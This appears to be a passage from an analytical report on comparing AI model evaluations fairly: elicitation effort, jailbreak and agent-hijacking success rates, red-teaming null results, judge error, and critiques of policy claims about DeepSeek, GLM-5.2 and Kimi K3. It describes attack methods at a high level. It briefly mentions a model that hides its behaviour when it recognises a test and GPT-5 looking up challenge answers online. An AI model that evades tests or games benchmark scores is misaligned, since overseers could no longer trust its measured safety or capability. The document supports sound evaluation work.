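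The bounds also need to allow for chance. In the example where B could gain up to 15 points, A's true lead lies between 5 points (55 − 50) and 25 points (60 − 35). With 1,000 tasks per model, sampling error widens that range by about 4 points at each end, and A still leads. With 100 tasks, it widens the range by more than 13 points at each end, and the range includes zero. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested how well models predict the answers of 430 real people. At first, 117 differences looked statistically clear, but 15 of them no longer did once the researchers allowed for both missing answers and chance.

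The bounds are deliberately pessimistic because they combine the worst case for one model with the best case for the other. If both teams left out the same useful tool, adding it would probably raise both scores. So when the intervals overlap, the ranking is uncertain, but a reversal may still be unlikely. For propensity claims, the shortfall can be negative, so the range also has to extend below the observed rate.

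### The tipping point

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess the possible gain can calculate the gain that would change the answer. For a less-tested system B, the tipping point is

S_A − S_B + (any further gain allowed for A).

In METR's comparison, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38% after two to three engineer-weeks of elicitation, and GPT-4o scored 30% without that work. If further elicitation wouldn't raise Sonnet's score, the tipping point is a gain of 8 points for GPT-4o. In the prompting study described earlier, better prompts alone added about 2 points to one model and 13 to another, and changing the scaffold has sometimes added far more. A gain of 8 points is well within that range, so we can't conclude from these scores that Sonnet was the more capable model. A 40-point lead would be much stronger evidence, because elicitation has added that much only in the most extreme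 cases.

Gains in points can mislead when scores are high. GPT-4o failed 70% of the tasks, so it would have had to solve about one in nine of those to gain 8 points. A model at 85% that trails another at 93% also needs 8 points, but it would have to solve more than half of the tasks it failed. It helps to calculate the tipping point both in points and as a share of failed tasks before comparing it with gains seen elsewhere.

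For attacks, the tipping point can be a number of tries. Suppose testers achieved 80% of their goals against system A with 1,000 tries per goal, and 60% against system B with 100. The extrapolation formula from Feng and colleagues can be rearranged to give the number of tries N at which the success rate reaches a target τ:

N = n × [(1 − R(n)) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

If α is 0.4 for system B, N is 100 × (0.4/0.2)^2.5, or about 570. B would reach A's 80% well before 1,000 tries, so it would probably look worse if both systems received the same budget. Feng and colleagues checked the method on three combinations of attack, model and judge, using 200 tries per goal to predict how many tries a 95% success rate would take. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The largest error was about 20%, and an error of that size would still leave N below 1,000.

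### Matching budgets from logs

If the testers kept the result of every try, an evaluator can compare the systems at the same number of tries. Suppose a team tried six prompts on model A and got scores of 40, 42, 45, 47, 50 and 58, but tried only two on model B and got 46 and 52. The team reports the best score for each model, so A leads by 58 to 52.

Averaging the higher score in every possible pair of A's six scores gives an estimate of what the team would have reported for A after only two prompts. The average across the 15 pairs is 50.9. At two prompts each, A's 6-point lead becomes a deficit of about 1 point. With so few scores, a 1-point difference is not meaningful, but the calculation shows that the extra prompts could account for A's whole lead.

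In general, if m logged scores run from v₁ (the lowest) to v_m (the highest), the expected best of n tries is

Σ vⱼ × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n),

where the sum runs over all the scores and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When each try simply succeeds or fails, this becomes the formula given earlier for drawing an attack success curve.

Attack logs often record many tries at some goals and few at others. Feng and colleagues simulated this by giving each goal a random number of tries, averaging about 50, and then predicted the success rate at 200 tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, they predicted 66.6% for one attack method and 78.3% for another, and the true rates were 66.9% and 83.3%. Uneven logs are therefore usable, but a gap of a few points between two systems could be prediction error.

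Earlier machine-learning researchers estimated the expected best of n by repeatedly sampling at random from their results. Dodge and colleagues replaced the sampling with a direct formula and proposed that researchers report the estimate for a range of tuning budgets. They tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) and a neural network. The simple model had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, and the neural network did with more. Reporting only the best of 50 would have shown the neural network ahead, with 40.5% accuracy to 39.8%. They also used the method to infer unreported effort. Matching one published result, whose paper did not describe how the model was tuned, took 55 tries and about 18 days of computing on a graphics processor.

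Researchers disagree about which formula is best. Dodge and colleagues let the same try appear more than once in a selection, which would give 50.2 instead of 50.9 in the example. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this version's estimates are too low on average and derived the formula used here. In one of its simulations, the bias made the wrong classifier look better. It also found that a common way of calculating 95% confidence intervals (the bootstrap) produced intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time by 20 tries. But *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. Its results suggest that a slightly biased estimate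 can be worth using if it varies less. If the two formulas disagree about which system leads, the result is too close to show which is better.

### When equal tuning erased an advantage

Machine-learning researchers had already seen that unequal tuning could change results. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-tested the LSTM, a 1997 neural network design, against two newer designs with better published results. They tuned all three with the same automatic software. The table gives each design's perplexity on a standard text collection, where a lower number means better prediction.

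| Design | Published result | After the same tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS, a design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All the models were similar in size (24 to 28 million parameters). The LSTM went from last place to first because it improved by 10.7 points and the others by only 3 to 4. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM. They thought it more likely that the Recurrent Highway Network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they called nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

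*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared variants of GANs, a popular type of image generator. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat an early version.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested claims that new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Tuning a single setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe doubled a small model's training speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the new optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest models tested. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because even similar optimizers worked best with very different settings.

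*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) found that one language model design had a prediction error 0.199 lower than another's when both used the same settings, but 0.235 higher when the researchers searched eight settings for each.

These studies trained models from scratch, so their effect sizes don't carry over to eliciting finished models. But they show that a published lead can come entirely from tuning, even when nobody intended to favour one side.

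### When testers find nothing

Testers sometimes report no successful attacks or no misbehaviour at all. As shown earlier, n independent tries with success probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If testers get no successes in 1,000 tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With no successes in 100 tries, it could be as high as about 3%. Suppose testers succeed twice in 1,000 tries against system A and never in 100 tries against system B. If B's true rate were the same 0.2% as A's, 100 tries would still produce no successes 82% of the time, so B could look safer only because it was tested less. FAR.AI's lower bounds on the cost of breaking two models also come from a search that found nothing.

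The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that test prompts often come from a small number of templates, so a model that refuses one prompt will tend to refuse others from the same template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. Using 526 in place of 1,000 raises the upper limit from 0.3% to nearly 0.6%, although Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation.

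An upper limit describes how often one procedure succeeds. It doesn't show whether the procedure could have found a danger that was there. Kaur measures this by comparing two probabilities: q₁, the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The evidence from one failed campaign, in bits, is

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|.

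One bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the campaign fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. Failure is nine times as likely for a safe model, so it provides 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. If both rates are 0.9, failure is equally likely for safe and unsafe models, so it provides no evidence, even though the campaign has a high attack success rate. The table shows how a failed campaign should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought a model was 50% likely to be unsafe.

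| Success against unsafe models (q₁) | Success against safe models (q₀) | Evidence from one failure | Chance the model is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 bits | 44% |

The last row shows how unequal elicitation affects null results. Suppose a team has spent years attacking models like A but is new to models like B. Its campaign would break 90% of unsafe models like A, 30% of unsafe models like B, and 10% of safe models of either kind. If the campaign fails against both systems, A is 10% likely to be unsafe and B is 44% likely, although a report would show the same result for each.

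Filling in this table requires a positive control, which means running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. In a comparison, each system needs its own control that is as similar to it as possible, such as a version trained not to refuse. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

One successful run on the control isn't enough to estimate q₁ well. Even if a campaign succeeds in nine of ten independent runs, the 95% interval for q₁ is about 0.55 to nearly 1. At the low end, with q₀ still at 0.1, a failed campaign provides about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. The testers also need q₀, which they could estimate on a model they have good reason to think is safe. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, that limit gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. A positive control can still mislead if the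 tested model recognises the test and hides its behaviour while the control doesn't.

### Separating judge error from effort

A difference between two scores may also come from the judge's mistakes. More elicitation effort would not fix those mistakes, so an evaluator should correct for judge error before calculating a tipping point.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate, 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system's answers, but one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The expected score is

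(hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)),

where the hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The figures in the example imply these rates:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's hit rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
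| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would look for unequal effort to explain a 14-point gap that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example of such errors, a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

To correct the scores, people label a sample of each system's answers and use it to estimate the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the standard correction, which comes from disease screening:

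true rate = (score − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate).

For system A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference between them disappears.

Labelling only one system's answers and using the same error rates for both saves work, but it can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded the true difference.

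Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from about −64 to +53 points. It was this wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points. An evaluator with a judge this weak should find a better one or have people grade more answers.

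Judge error also weakens null results. If a judge catches only 20% of real successes and raises no false alarms, recording no successes in 1,000 tries is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%, five times the limit for a perfect judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge with roughly that hit rate and concluded that, without separate human labels, a measured rate of 0% put no limit on the true failure rate. The example above gives a limit only because it assumes the hit rate is known.

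### When no correction is possible

Matching budgets requires a record of every try. If the testers kept only the best result, an evaluator can't tell what fewer tries would have produced. A best score of 58 might have come from six prompts that all scored between 55 and 58, or from one lucky prompt when the other five scored about 40. Cutting the budget would barely lower the score in the first case but would lower it a lot in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues say that, for this reason, problems with attack success rates are often infeasible to correct afterwards.

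Tuning from before the test is even harder to count. Dodge and colleagues note that people learn over the years which settings suit a popular model, so they start their search from better settings, and there may be no way to measure how much that experience helped. Giving both models 50 tries doesn't remove this advantage. Even recent tuning often goes unrecorded. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% reported the number of tuning trials.

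Adaptive attacks break the assumption that tries are independent. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Applying the 3/n rule to 100 failed messages would give an upper limit of 3%, but a single failed trial gives an upper limit of 95%. A second trial requires a different expert who starts again without the first expert's notes.

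An evaluator can still compare two adaptive logs at equal effort by cutting the longer one short. Suppose an expert broke system A on attempt 60 and gave up on system B after attempt 20. After 20 attempts, the expert had broken neither system, so this pair of campaigns provides no evidence that B is more secure. The evaluator can't shuffle A's 60 attempts to estimate how often 20 would have been enough, because the later attempts depended on what the expert learned from the earlier ones. The evaluator also can't tell from the log what would have happened to B on attempts 21 to 60.

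An evaluator without logs can still calculate bounds and tipping points, because these require only the final scores and an assumption about possible gains. If nothing comparable supports that assumption, the evaluator can still report the tipping point, for example: "B would overtake A if better elicitation raised B's score by more than 8 points. We have no evidence about whether it would."

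## Checking headline comparisons used in policy

Officials, legislators and think tanks have cited several comparisons of Chinese and American models, in some cases to argue for bans. To check such a comparison, a reader needs to know what the testers claimed, what they held equal, what access they had to each system, who tuned the test and on which model, and how the people who repeated the result worded it.

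### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

At the end of January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that a program that searches automatically for jailbreaks had succeeded on all 50 harmful requests they tried with DeepSeek's R1, but on only 26% of them with OpenAI's o1-preview. They drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400.

Cisco ran the same program on each model. It set the randomness of the answers to zero, so sending the same text again would have gained little. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or under a dollar per request, which shows that a cheap attack worked on R1.

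Cisco's post leaves out other details that matter in a comparison: the number of attempts per request, the model on which the researchers developed the program, and whether they reached R1 through DeepSeek's own service. Commenters on the post asked which size of R1 Cisco had tested and how to reproduce the results. Cisco counted an affirmative answer as a success and does not report checking whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

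Even so, unequal effort probably doesn't explain why R1 did worse than o1-preview. R1's rate was already at the maximum, so more attempts could have raised only o1-preview's. The two rates would have been equal only if the program had broken all 37 requests on which it had failed. The margins of error are wide with only 50 requests, but R1's true rate was probably at least 94% and o1-preview's between about 16% and 40%.

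SecurityWeek reports that attack success rates for other models ranged from 36% to 96%. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, the 96% belonged to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That is 48 successes out of 50, two fewer than against R1, and the difference could easily be chance. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but the test is weak evidence for that because another company's model did about as badly.

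Cisco's later work is more cautious about relying on single figures. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant to single prompts (2.19% of attacks succeeded), but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant in conversation (7.89%). The attack success rate rose from 18% to 73% in conversation for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 35 points for Nova Lite, another Amazon model. They conclude that single-prompt rates alone may not be enough to base security decisions on.

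### How a think tank reversed the figures

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited Cisco's test in arguing for a ban on DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to address TikTok. It contrasted R1 with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, saying that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" and Gemini blocked 64%.

The GPT-4o figure can't be right. If the second-lowest attack success rate, after o1-preview's, was 36%, no other model blocked more than 64% of the requests. Readers commenting under Cisco's chart gave 86% as ChatGPT's failure rate and complained that GPT-4o had not done much better than R1. TechRadar also reports 86% as an attack success rate, but attributes it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist.

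CSIS seems to have mistaken the share of attacks that succeeded for the share the model blocked. If so, GPT-4o blocked only 14% of attacks, and its lead over R1 was 14 points instead of 86. The Gemini figure probably contains the same error.

The commentary also states that DeepSeek is "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals" than other models. This figure probably comes from a red-teaming exercise by the company Enkrypt AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* summarizes the exercise. Enkrypt AI measured how often R1 produced harmful output in a test. Measuring how often criminals exploit a model would require data on actual crimes.

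Some of CSIS's case doesn't depend on these figures. CSIS objects that Chinese law gives the government access to user data and that anyone can alter the safeguards of a downloaded model. The second objection applies equally to Llama. But CSIS also argues that Western models largely prevent the misuse that DeepSeek allows, and the corrected figures for GPT-4o and Llama contradict that.

The press also misdescribed the method. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts. The 50 prompts were harmful requests, and the program searched for ways to get each one answered. Readers would have assumed that every model faced the same fixed list of tricks, but the effort a search takes can differ greatly between models.

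### NIST's report on DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, makes two widely quoted safeguard claims about R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

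The summary does not explain how CAISI chose its attacks. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the hijacking tests used AgentDojo. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the jailbreaks were public prompts.

The choice of attacks could have biased the result in either direction. CAISI had earlier developed its strongest AgentDojo attacks against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reusing those would probably have made Opus 4 look worse than it should. Well-known public attacks would have made the US models look better than they should if the US companies had already patched them. Before relying on the size of the gap, a reader would need to know whether CAISI picked the strongest attack for each model and how many attempts each model faced.

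Better attacks on the US models would narrow the jailbreaking gap but probably not close it. CAISI's new hijacking attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 34. The same increase in odds would raise the US models' jailbreaking rate from 8% to 75%, still below the 94% it was compared with. This is only a rough guide, because it applies a hijacking result to jailbreaking.

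The "12 times" ratio is less reliable because it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt hijacks one agent 5% of the time and another 60% of the time, a ratio of 12. If attempts are independent, five of them would hijack the first agent at least once 23% of the time and the second 99% of the time, a ratio of about 4. After 25 attempts, the ratio would be 1.4. An official who warns that a model is 12 times easier to hijack should therefore say how many attempts the attacker gets. Reporting the two rates would also help. For example, Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in one set of tests, hijackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of attempts and never succeeded with the leading US model.

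CAISI's access to the models also differed. TechRepublic says that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the companies' services, but this can be true only of the open-weight models. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to someone who hosts the model without extra filters, and people using DeepSeek's own app might see different behaviour.

### What officials and critics made of it

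Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The first statement fits the best American models, but not all of them. In December 2025, CAISI published scores on eight capability benchmarks for all of these models except GPT-5-mini, and for a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on six of the eight and lost on the two cyber benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best US model scored 90.2%.

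The US models' largest leads were in cyber and software, as NIST reported, but its wording makes the software lead sound bigger than it was. NIST wrote that the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" in those areas. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% and V3.1 solved 54.8%. That is 22% more tasks but a difference of only 12 percentage points. On the cyber benchmark Cybench, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40.0%, a large gap on either measure.

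CAISI also looks for scores that a model did not earn. It read transcripts and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online. Cybench has 40 challenges, so these cases could have accounted for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead if CAISI had left them in the results.

Lutnick's second statement doesn't follow from the first. A model's programming skill doesn't determine whether it is safe to use or easy to hijack. The safeguard results are better evidence of danger, but they cover only one company's models, not foreign AI in general.

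Other officials used the report to support legislation and the agency itself. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped it would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Senator Ted Budd cited it in a letter supporting CAISI and called for more research of this kind (Budd, 2026). The hijacking result matters more for such a ban than the jailbreaking one, because an agency has much more reason to worry that an outsider's email could take over its software than that its own staff will ask for malware.

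Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report a political "hit piece". Hartford discloses that he makes models with their refusals removed, which gives him a stake in the argument. His strongest point is that the report contains no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, and that people who run them on their own machines send nothing to China. It is therefore wrong to cite the report as proof of spying. But this point doesn't refute the 12-times finding, because an agent can be easy to hijack without a backdoor.

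Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral. This is partly right. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which Hartford calls very easy to jailbreak, but one American open-weight model is too few to show whether weak safeguards are specific to DeepSeek or common among open-weight models. NIST's summary gives a single figure for the US models, so it doesn't show which is true.

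His objection to CAISI's private benchmarks is harder to judge, because outsiders can't check a private test but developers can't train on it either. CAISI's next major report depended heavily on this trade-off.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. This means V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results instead put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

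CAISI treated the models much more evenly than many published comparisons do. It ran every model in the same ReAct scaffold with the same token budgets, and it used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4. To check its installation, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

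The budgets were 1 million weighted tokens per task on two agent benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. CAISI counts each token the model writes at full weight, each new token it reads at 23%, and all the tokens it reads, including repeats, at a further 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new, would use 830,000 weighted tokens, so these limits are looser than they look.

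Most of the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from the choice of tasks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
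| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |

V4 was ahead on all three mathematics benchmarks and one in science. It was far behind on the cyber benchmark and on the two tests that DeepSeek could not have seen in full. V4 may have been trained on material close to the public tests, or it may be weaker at the kinds of work where it was behind. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and critics couldn't investigate because CAISI had not yet described PortBench in detail when it published the report.

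Equal budgets and a common scaffold don't rule out unequal elicitation, because the scaffold could suit one model better. The tipping point is the gain V4 would need from better elicitation to match Opus 4.6. CAISI combined the benchmarks on a scale where 200 points correspond to a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4 would need about three times its current odds. On tasks it solves 44% of the time, that means rising to about 70%.

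On a real benchmark the average would rise less, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose V4 had an 80% chance of success on each of half the tasks and an 8% chance on each of the rest, for an average of 44%. Tripling the odds would raise those chances to 92% and 21%, and the average to about 57%. A benchmark average can therefore make a threefold difference in odds look smaller than it is.

Elicitation has produced gains this large. In a study cited earlier, thorough elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software tasks from 33% to 62%, slightly more than tripling its odds of success. But to match Opus 4.6, V4 would need to average a gain of that size across five domains while Opus 4.6 gained nothing. CAISI's finding that V4 was behind Opus 4.6 is therefore fairly secure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260, was even further ahead of V4, with odds more than ten times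 as high.

The eight-month estimate of the lag is much less certain. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points higher, so the frontier was gaining roughly 33 points a month. If better elicitation added 100 more points to V4's score than to the US models' scores, the lag would shrink to about five months. That would only require multiplying V4's relative odds of success by about 1.8, equivalent to a rise from 44% to 58% on tasks of equal difficulty. V4's published margin of error is 28 points, or less than one month of progress, but it doesn't account for elicitation. The lag could also be longer than eight months, because newer frontier models tend to gain the most from larger token budgets.

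### GLM-5.2 and attacks chosen for each model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) explains how the testers chose their attacks. In the hijacking tests, the attacker had four possible goals and could hide instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on a development set, picked the one that worked best for each model, goal and hiding place, and tested it on separate scenarios. For malicious cyber requests, it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks against each model.

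This is a good way to equalize effort, because every model faces the same range of attacks and nobody has to assume that one jailbreak works best on all of them. The report mentions using separate scenarios for the final score for hijacking but not for jailbreaks. There are only 30 cyber requests, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a jailbreak that came out best partly by luck could noticeably raise a model's score.

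GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks. CAISI then ran an automated red-teaming system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This test covered one attack goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model. In its summary, CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Later in the report, it called GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. The summary's more cautious wording better suits such a narrow test.

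In the mathematics tests, CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI probably used the prompt only for GLM-5.2, since GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro have the same mathematics scores in this evaluation as in the V4 report, which CAISI published before GLM-5.2 existed. GLM-5.2 averaged 97% on the three tests with the prompt, compared with 96% for V4 Pro. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have averaged roughly 87% to 92%, well behind V4 Pro.

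A sentence or two of formatting in the prompt could change which Chinese model looked better at mathematics. CAISI was right to use the developer's recommended prompt, since a user who follows the developer's advice would too. But the other models might also have gained from a similar prompt. In this case the unequal tuning favoured a Chinese model, which counts against the charge that CAISI tilts its tests toward American models.

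In the report, CAISI matched its access to the models to what it was measuring. To measure capability, it tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off and left every model's trained refusals in place. To measure security and safeguards, it tested the US models as the public gets them and the open-weight models without added filters, as someone hosting them would run them. CAISI notes that its prompting results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

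An agency can use a sound method for each test and still choose which tests to publish. In its earlier reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2, CAISI measured how far the models repeated Chinese government narratives, but its GLM-5.2 report has no such section. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing this information and why it lacked a permanent leader. Committing to capability benchmarks in advance doesn't prevent this kind of selection.

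### Kimi K3 on a single benchmark

The American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model before releasing its weights.

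ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models reached it in 20 on average. In a second test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best US models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the most capable models in earlier tests.

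The report also places K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability over time, based only on its ExploitBench results. The other models' positions are based on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. UK AISI and CAISI disclose this and draw a wider margin of error for K3. But a margin of error calculated from one benchmark can't show how K3 would do on other kinds of cyber work.

The GLM-5.2 report shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Anthropic's Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, but trailed it by 66% to 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The second difference could be chance, but the large lead clearly did not carry over. K3's position on the chart could be too high or too low for the same reason, and giving it more attempts at ExploitBench would not correct this.

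GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also differs between two reports. The joint report gives it 24%, compared with 32% for K3, but CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%. If a change in set-up caused this 2.6-point difference, the effect was about a third the size of K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint report.

The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test is therefore a reasonable comparison of capability, but not of how much help the public versions would give a criminal.

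### Comparing eight months with four to seven

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber. This is a shorter lag than CAISI's estimate of eight months, but the two estimates cover different models and skills. For each open-weight model, the table shows how much earlier a comparable leading closed model was released.

| Open-weight model | CAISI, all domains | CAISI, cyber | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | UK AISI, simulated network attack |
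| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | No estimate given | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

Both institutes estimated four months for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, and both matched it with Opus 4.6. They used different tasks and budgets (UK AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each), so the estimate probably doesn't depend much on those choices. The eight-month and four-month figures differ mostly because the first is for V4 across five domains and the second is for GLM-5.2 in one.

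The agreement between UK AISI and CAISI doesn't show that elicitation was adequate, because both could have missed the same capabilities. UK AISI admits that it did no elicitation specific to open-weight models, and CAISI also used a general scaffold for agent tasks. UK AISI concluded that it had underestimated open-weight models only slightly, but it doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion. The only way to check would be to do the elicitation it skipped.

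UK AISI's headline also fits V4 less well than it fits GLM-5.2. In the simulated network attack, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it came out. V4's lag on that test must therefore be longer than seven months. UK AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer simulations.

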